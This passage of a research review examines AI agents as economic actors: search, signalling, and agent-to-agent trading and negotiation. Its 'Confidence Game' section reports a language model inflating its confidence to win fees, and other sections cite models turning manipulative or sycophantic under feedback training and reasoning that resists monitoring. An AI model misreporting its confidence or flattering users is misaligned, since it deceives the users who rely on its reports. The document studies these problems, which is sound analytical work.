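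Suppose assistants check only the date. The first consumer expects the caterer to be free half the time and the meal to succeed in half of those cases, so inspecting is worth 0.25, which is more than 0.2. If the caterer is busy, the chance that it is usually free falls from 50 percent to 1 percent, and everyone gives up. But this caterer is rarely busy, and an early success makes its record more robust, so the chance that consumers ever abandon it is only 1 in 99.

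Now suppose assistants check the date and the dietary needs together, and the market sees only "pass" or "fail". The first inspection is again worth 0.25, but it now fails 34 percent of the time, usually because of the diet. A failure is weaker evidence than before, so the chance that the caterer is usually free falls only to about 25 percent. That still reduces the value of another inspection to 0.13, below its cost. The market therefore loses a good caterer at least 34 percent of the time.

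| What assistants check | What the market sees | Chance of keeping the good caterer | Average long-run value per consumer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date only | Result | 99% | 0.29 |
| Date and diet | Pass or fail | At most 66% | At most 0.19 |
| Date and diet | Result of each check | 99% | 0.29 |

The last row, added to the paper's example, shows that the damage comes from combining the results. If the market can see that the diet was the problem, it doesn't lower its estimate of the caterer's availability. Lucier and colleagues prove more generally that more informative search cannot hurt in the long run if the market sees each result, one fee covers all the checks, and prices are fixed. They call reports of the individual results "transcripts", meaning records of test results rather than conversations.

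Because the meal in the example is free, the extra check saves the consumer nothing. In practice it would prevent some bad purchases, and the paper's simulations suggest that this benefit can be large. The simulations had 5,000 consumers and 15 firms with five screens each. When the market saw only pass or fail, an average of 6.7 firms remained in use if assistants checked all five screens, compared with 10.5 if they checked three. Consumers were still better off with five checks. When the market saw every result, 13.3 firms remained and consumers did better still, with a welfare estimate of 0.92 instead of 0.76. Combined reports therefore lose part of the benefit of better search, but they lose all of it only in some markets.

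Higher prices can harm consumers even when the market has full information. Stricter checks leave fewer suitable firms for each consumer, so each of those firms faces less competition and can charge more. Lucier and colleagues give an example in which consumers are worse off even though no firm leaves the market.

### Paying to be inspected

Immorlica and Lucier also examined how a platform might charge for access to shoppers' AI agents. *Subsidizing Sequential Search* (Candelas, Immorlica and Lucier, 2026) models firms that can pay part or all of a consumer's cost of inspecting them. Better firms are more likely to make a sale, so they offer at least as much as worse ones, and it makes sense for consumers to inspect the highest bidders first. But the best firms all offer the full cost, so consumers can no longer tell them apart.

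A platform that sells "inspection tokens" to these firms makes the most money by pricing them low enough to cause more inspection than is efficient. Since the firms pay for the tokens, consumers and the platform gain while the sellers lose. Immorlica's seminar abstract *Agentic Markets* describes a similar danger in walled gardens, where a platform profits from access to consumers' attention and from the opacity it creates.

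### Which questions moved

The group has made the most progress on AIs that act and on the platforms they use. The work on search also answers part of the market-design question, because a platform's rules include what it records and shares. *Magentic Marketplace* lets researchers test rules and AIs together, but the group has not yet worked out the best combination.

These papers partly answer whether sellers, platforms and consumers gain as groups. They leave open how outcomes differ among consumers, including what happens to people without AI. Lucier and colleagues assume that everyone has the same search costs and note that uneven adoption could change who benefits. The papers do not advance the questions about commitment, reputations built on visible effort, or how a user should phrase requests to an AI with different preferences. On training data, Immorlica has an unfinished project,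 and Rothschild and colleagues propose that assistants make tiny payments to publishers whose material they use in an answer.

None of the later papers keeps the essay's assumption that the AI's payoff depends only on the facts and the conversation. Rothschild and colleagues don't specify payoffs. Bansal and colleagues instruct each assistant to maximize a payoff that depends on what it buys. In the two theoretical papers on search, the AI has no payoff and only makes inspection cheaper or more informative, as in the older economic models of AI. Lucier and colleagues say their results apply to any search technology with the same information structure, and they leave misalignment between agents and the people they serve to future research.

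The change of subject was deliberate. In *Guiding the AI disruption to the Good Place*, a talk on this research program, Lara and Rothschild present simulated markets as a way to study agents with real authority instead of advisory roles. Neither "The Agentic Economy" nor the consumer-search paper cites the 2024 essay.

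## How have others used the essay, and does later evidence support it?

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) cite the 2024 essay in the introduction to *The Coasean Singularity?*, a handbook chapter on AI agents as market participants. They imagine agents that negotiate with several car dealerships, or that apply for jobs and argue for hiring the user, and they cite the essay for the job-seeking example. They mention it only in passing and use its general idea but not its formal model. Their example also goes beyond the essay, whose consultant can recommend jobs but cannot send an application.

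The chapter's title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who explained that firms exist because finding prices, negotiating and writing contracts in markets is costly. Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to cut these costs in three stages. In the first, people use agents for single tasks and still make every decision they made before. In the second, agents take over routine steps. In the third, firms redesign whole processes around agents that deal with other agents. The essay's model fits the first stage well but fits the third badly.

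The chapter also attributes misalignment to different causes than the essay does. An agent may fail because its user can't put their preferences into words, or because it misreads what the user wrote. Shahidi and colleagues expect better models to reduce misreading but leave much of the difficulty of expressing preferences. The essay describes a third problem, which better comprehension would not solve.

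*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) and *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) use reasoning similar to the essay's without citing it. Both treat a language model as a party with private information and its own aims.

### Does cheap writing weaken signals?

In the letter example, employers trust strong letters less once AI makes them easy to write. Galdin and Silbert's estimate for freelance hiring is consistent with this, but it describes an extreme case because written applications in their simulation carry no information. Real employers may still learn something from a letter written with AI.

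Shahidi and colleagues report research in which algorithmic help with application essays raised hiring rates significantly. This finding is compatible with "Generative AI as Economic Agents", because an applicant can gain from help that makes applicants as a group worse off, just as the professor would gain by using AI in secret. Comparing helped and unhelped applicants in the same market measures the individual's gain but misses most of the loss that comes once employers expect everyone to use AI.

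Shahidi and colleagues also point out that applications that take little effort to produce have led to congestion, and many firms report several times as many applications as in earlier years. Even if each application were as informative as before, somebody would have to read them all. The essay's letter example leaves this out, because its employer reads only one letter and reading it takes no effort.

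Employers can also look for other evidence. Shahidi and colleagues cite a large study in which job seekers interviewed by an AI had better outcomes than those interviewed by a person. If interviews become cheap enough to offer everyone, the weakening of letters matters less. The essay's example gives the employer no such alternative, so it shows how much value one signal can lose but little about how well the whole hiring process will work.

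### Does judging advice early distort it?

To address advice that only looks helpful, the essay suggests asking users how satisfied they are after they have acted on it. In the flat example, ratings based on results would favor the AI that warns of bad features over the one that mentions good features. The warnings are worth the most, although the AI that mentions good features scores highest when the advice is given.

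Such ratings can follow the essay's rule that the AI's payoff depends only on the conversation and the facts, because *Generative AI as Economic Agents* allows that payoff to include the user's anticipated benefit under some model of how people behave. A developer who knows the facts about a flat can predict whether the user will take it and show raters the likely result. The simulation's accuracy depends on that prediction. If the developer wrongly assumes that users check everything for themselves, misleading advice will look harmless.

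Evidence for the diagnosis is fairly good. Williams and colleagues (2025), whose work Arghal and colleagues review, found that manipulation emerges when developers optimize models on user feedback. Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that models are systematically sycophantic, meaning that they tell users what they want to hear. Neither result shows that later feedback would fix the problem.

Feedback about results can also change the user instead of the AI. Doula and colleagues (2026) ran a pilot study with 180 participants, also described by Arghal and colleagues, in which people learned after each item whether the assistant had been right and were scored on their own decisions. People checked more often and blindly accepted wrong recommendations roughly half as often. The assistant gave advice in the same way throughout.

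### Do models behave as if they had preferences?

*The Confidence Game* tests the essay's main idea most directly, though under different assumptions. A user can do a task alone, which takes effort but always works, or pay an AI a smaller fee to try it. Before the user decides, the AI reports high or low confidence. Suppose success is worth 10, doing the task takes 4 in effort and the fee is 1. Working alone yields 6, so delegating is better only if the AI's chance of success is above 70 percent.

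The user doesn't know whether the AI is honest or capable, and sees its result only after delegating. A strategic AI tries to collect fees over two rounds, so it has to weigh a fee now against its reputation later. Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is never an equilibrium. If the user believed every report, a failure after a confident report would look like bad luck. The AI would then exaggerate, because doing so wouldn't harm its reputation.

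They then put a language model in the AI's role and told it its true chance of success, so that it could not misjudge its own ability. They tested 100 combinations of the user's beliefs and the importance of the current fee. The model reported high confidence on 56 percent of the tasks it would probably fail, and almost never understated its confidence on the others.

The model exaggerated a lot, but less than the theory predicts. Where the only equilibrium was to claim high confidence on every hard task, it did so about 72 percent of the time. It estimated a 68 percent chance that the user would accept a confident report, although the user in the game was certain to accept. It also behaved as if one failure could ruin a reputation that would have survived.

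The model's choices were nevertheless consistent with its own expectations. When its stated payoffs for the two reports differed, it chose the report with the higher payoff 95 percent of the time. The result therefore supports the essay's approach of describing a model by a payoff more than its use of equilibrium, which also requires each player to predict the others correctly. This model didn't. An economist who assumed equilibrium would have got the direction of the distortion right but overestimated its size.

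Two features of the experiment limit its relevance to the essay. The AI's payoff depends on whether the user delegates, which the essay's formula excludes. The researchers also specified the payoff in their instructions, whereas the essay bases its argument on preferences left by training, which it distinguishes from those induced by a prompt. The experiment shows that a model can pursue a payoff it is given, which is easier to establish than that it already has one.

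A second test, on multiple-choice mathematics questions, comes a little closer because the model had to judge its own chances of being right. Asked directly, with no game and no fee, it reported an average confidence of 82 percent and answered 73 percent of the questions correctly. Training may have left it with a preference for sounding sure, or it may have been a poor judge of its own answers; the test can't separate the two. Inside the game, the gap between confidence and accuracy doubled. The reports also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, as the difference in average confidence between them fell from 28.5 percentage points to 13.9.

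Arghal and colleagues also calculated that a user who takes the AI's exaggerated reports at face value would lose 68 percent of the gains that an honest AI would bring. A user who knew exactly how the AI exaggerates could recover about 20 of those 68 percentage points. No user could recover the other 48, because the reports no longer contain the information. Similarly, in the essay's example of truthful but worthless advice, a user who recognizes what the AI is doing can avoid bad decisions but still doesn't get the missing facts.

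More capable AI helps only up to a point. If every AI is strategic, the trusting user does worse than with no AI until about 64 percent of the AIs are capable. Even when all of the AIs are capable, the user still loses 36 percent of the possible gains.

### Objections to treating AI as a self-interested party

Rauba and colleagues defend the broader approach and answer three objections. They apply the economic concept of a principal-agent problem to people who delegate to language models and to systems in which one model supervises others. Such a problem arises when one party delegates work to another that knows more and has different goals.

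One objection is that people often fail to maximize anything, so there is little reason to expect language models to do so. Rauba and colleagues reply that developers explicitly train models to optimize an objective, which makes the assumption more suitable for AI than for humans. But training a model to optimize an objective doesn't guarantee that the model will pursue it, and the essay's own account of misalignment depends on this difference. The 95 percent figure from *The Confidence Game* better supports the assumption, because it measures what a model did.

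Another objection is that better technology will let supervisors see everything an AI does, which would remove its private information. Rauba and colleagues answer that much of a model's computation is hard to interpret, that its stated reasoning may not match its actual reasoning, and that checking takes time. If checking every step took longer than doing the task, nobody would delegate. The last argument is the strongest because it would hold even if researchers could read a model's internal workings perfectly.

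The remaining objection is that the remedies economists use on people won't work on AI. Rauba and colleagues think at least two would, limiting the possible outcomes and rewarding effort. Limits are easy to transfer, since a user can cap what an agent may spend. Rewards are harder because they have to work through training, which only the developer controls.

### What happens when agents trade?

The essay's AI talks only to its own user, but agents have since made deals with one another for real people. In *Project Deal*, which ran in December 2025, Anthropic interviewed participants about what they wanted to buy and sell, then let its Claude agents post listings, haggle and close deals. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) recounts that about seventy people took part and their agents closed 186 deals, worth more than $4,000 in total.

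Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted briefly with Claude about their reading tastes. Each employee's agent then traded with the others' agents to get a book that employee would enjoy. Participants also ranked ten books so the company could check how accurately each agent represented its user's tastes.

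The agents ranked 61 percent of pairs of books in the same order as the people they represented. Ten books make 45 pairs, and a random ranking would get about half of them right, so the agents beat chance by roughly five pairs. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for a five-minute conversation, though the agents still got nearly two in five pairs wrong.

The agents did well once trading began. The market fell short mainly because they lacked information about their participants, and less because they traded poorly. This suggests that the most urgent problem for such agents may be not knowing what the user wants, which can happen without misaligned preferences. The essay can account for this problem, since in its search example the user knows their own taste and has to tell the AI. But the user in that example can state their taste as a number, and few readers could do that for novels.

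Anthropic also re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. This result fits the essay's claim that users don't directly control an AI's preferences, although it may instead reflect differences in the models' negotiating skill.

### Telling agents more can make them do worse

Erdogan and colleagues tested what happens when agents know more about each other, which might help if missing information is the problem. They used ten models, told every agent to maximize its own gain, and changed only the information the agents had. In each negotiation or auction of the main study, separate copies of one model played all the parts.

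In the trading game, two agents exchanged goods that they valued differently. With "coarse" information, each agent knew which good the other preferred, and with "full" information, it knew the exact values. In bargaining over a single item, coarse information revealed only whether some price would benefit both sides. In the auction, which had three buyers and three sellers, it revealed how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost.

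| Setting and measure | Model | Coarse information | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade, share of possible gains | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Trade, share of possible gains | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Bargaining, score from 0 to 1 | GPT-6 Sol | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Bargaining, score from 0 to 1 | Grok 4.7 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| Auction, share of possible gains | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
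| Auction, share of possible gains | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

The bargaining score is 1 for an even split and 0 for no deal. If an item costs the seller 40 and is worth 80 to the buyer, a price of 60 scores 1 and a price of 50 scores 0.75.

The auction is the simplest example of how knowledge can hurt both traders. If the same seller knows that the item is worth 80 to the buyer, she may ask for 70, while a buyer who knows that it costs the seller 40 may offer 50. Each is trying to capture more of the gain. Because the offer is below the asking price and the auction has only one round, there is no sale, and they lose a trade that would have created 40 in value.

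The effect was more mixed in the trading game. With full information, several models made more counteroffers that helped the agent making them but reduced the total gain. GPT-6 Sol was already close to the maximum with coarse information, so it had little room to improve. Claude Sonnet 5 had been missing good trades, and exact values helped it find them.

The essay discusses how other people react when AI reduces the effort a task takes, and these results extend that point to AI that provides better information. Erdogan and colleagues add that the size and even the direction of the effect depend on which model is used. If an economist represents "the AI" in a market by a single set of preferences, the result may therefore not hold when firms switch models.

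### Can a veto preserve the essay's model?

The essay anticipates AI agents that take actions themselves. According to a footnote, its model still applies to them if the user can veto those actions. The sign-off policy in its résumé-screening example extends this idea to decisions that nobody reviews individually.

This works for a simple purchase. An agent finds a kettle for $30, the user sees the price and the model, and the agent doesn't buy it until the user presses a button. A standing rule, such as "buy any of these three kettles for less than $35", works nearly as well, because the user can foresee what the agent will buy.

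A negotiation is different, because some of the agent's actions affect the outcome before there is anything to approve. Erdogan and colleagues describe a buyer who wants to pay $500 but would go as high as $1,000. The buyer's agent needs to know the higher figure to decide when to walk away. If it reveals that figure, the seller's agent may hold out for $950. The buyer can veto that deal, but the seller's agent will still know the figure, and a deal at $600 may no longer be available. In the essay's model, telling the AI a secret carries no such risk, because the AI communicates only with its user.

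A veto is also weak protection against missed opportunities. A participant in Project Swap who could turn down a dull book would still not learn that a better one had been on offer two trades earlier. To find out, the participant would have to read through the agent's negotiations, which is much of the work they had handed over. Rauba and colleagues' argument about monitoring implies that a user with many deals to approve will accept most of them unread.

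Keeping the veto can also put users at a disadvantage. If buyers can cancel whatever their agents agree to, a seller's agent has less reason to make a concession in return for a promise, and may keep looking for another buyer. An agent whose agreements are binding can make deals that wouldn't be available if its user could back out. Users may therefore give up the veto willingly, as people already do when they authorize a broker to trade for them.

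Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, expect agents to transact at scales and speeds beyond direct human oversight. They propose treating agent markets as sandboxes, sealed off from the human economy to varying degrees. People who can't review each deal could still control what crosses the boundary, such as how much money an agent may bring in. That limit would protect them from ruin, but the agents' behavior would still determine who gets what within it.

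An economist could keep some of the essay's approach by widening the transcript to include the agents' messages to each other, including their offers and acceptances. The AI would still rank transcripts, and the user would still know some things that the AI doesn't. But the user would no longer move last. They would make their main decisions at the start, when they choose a model, tell it what they want and set its limits, before they know which offers it will receive.
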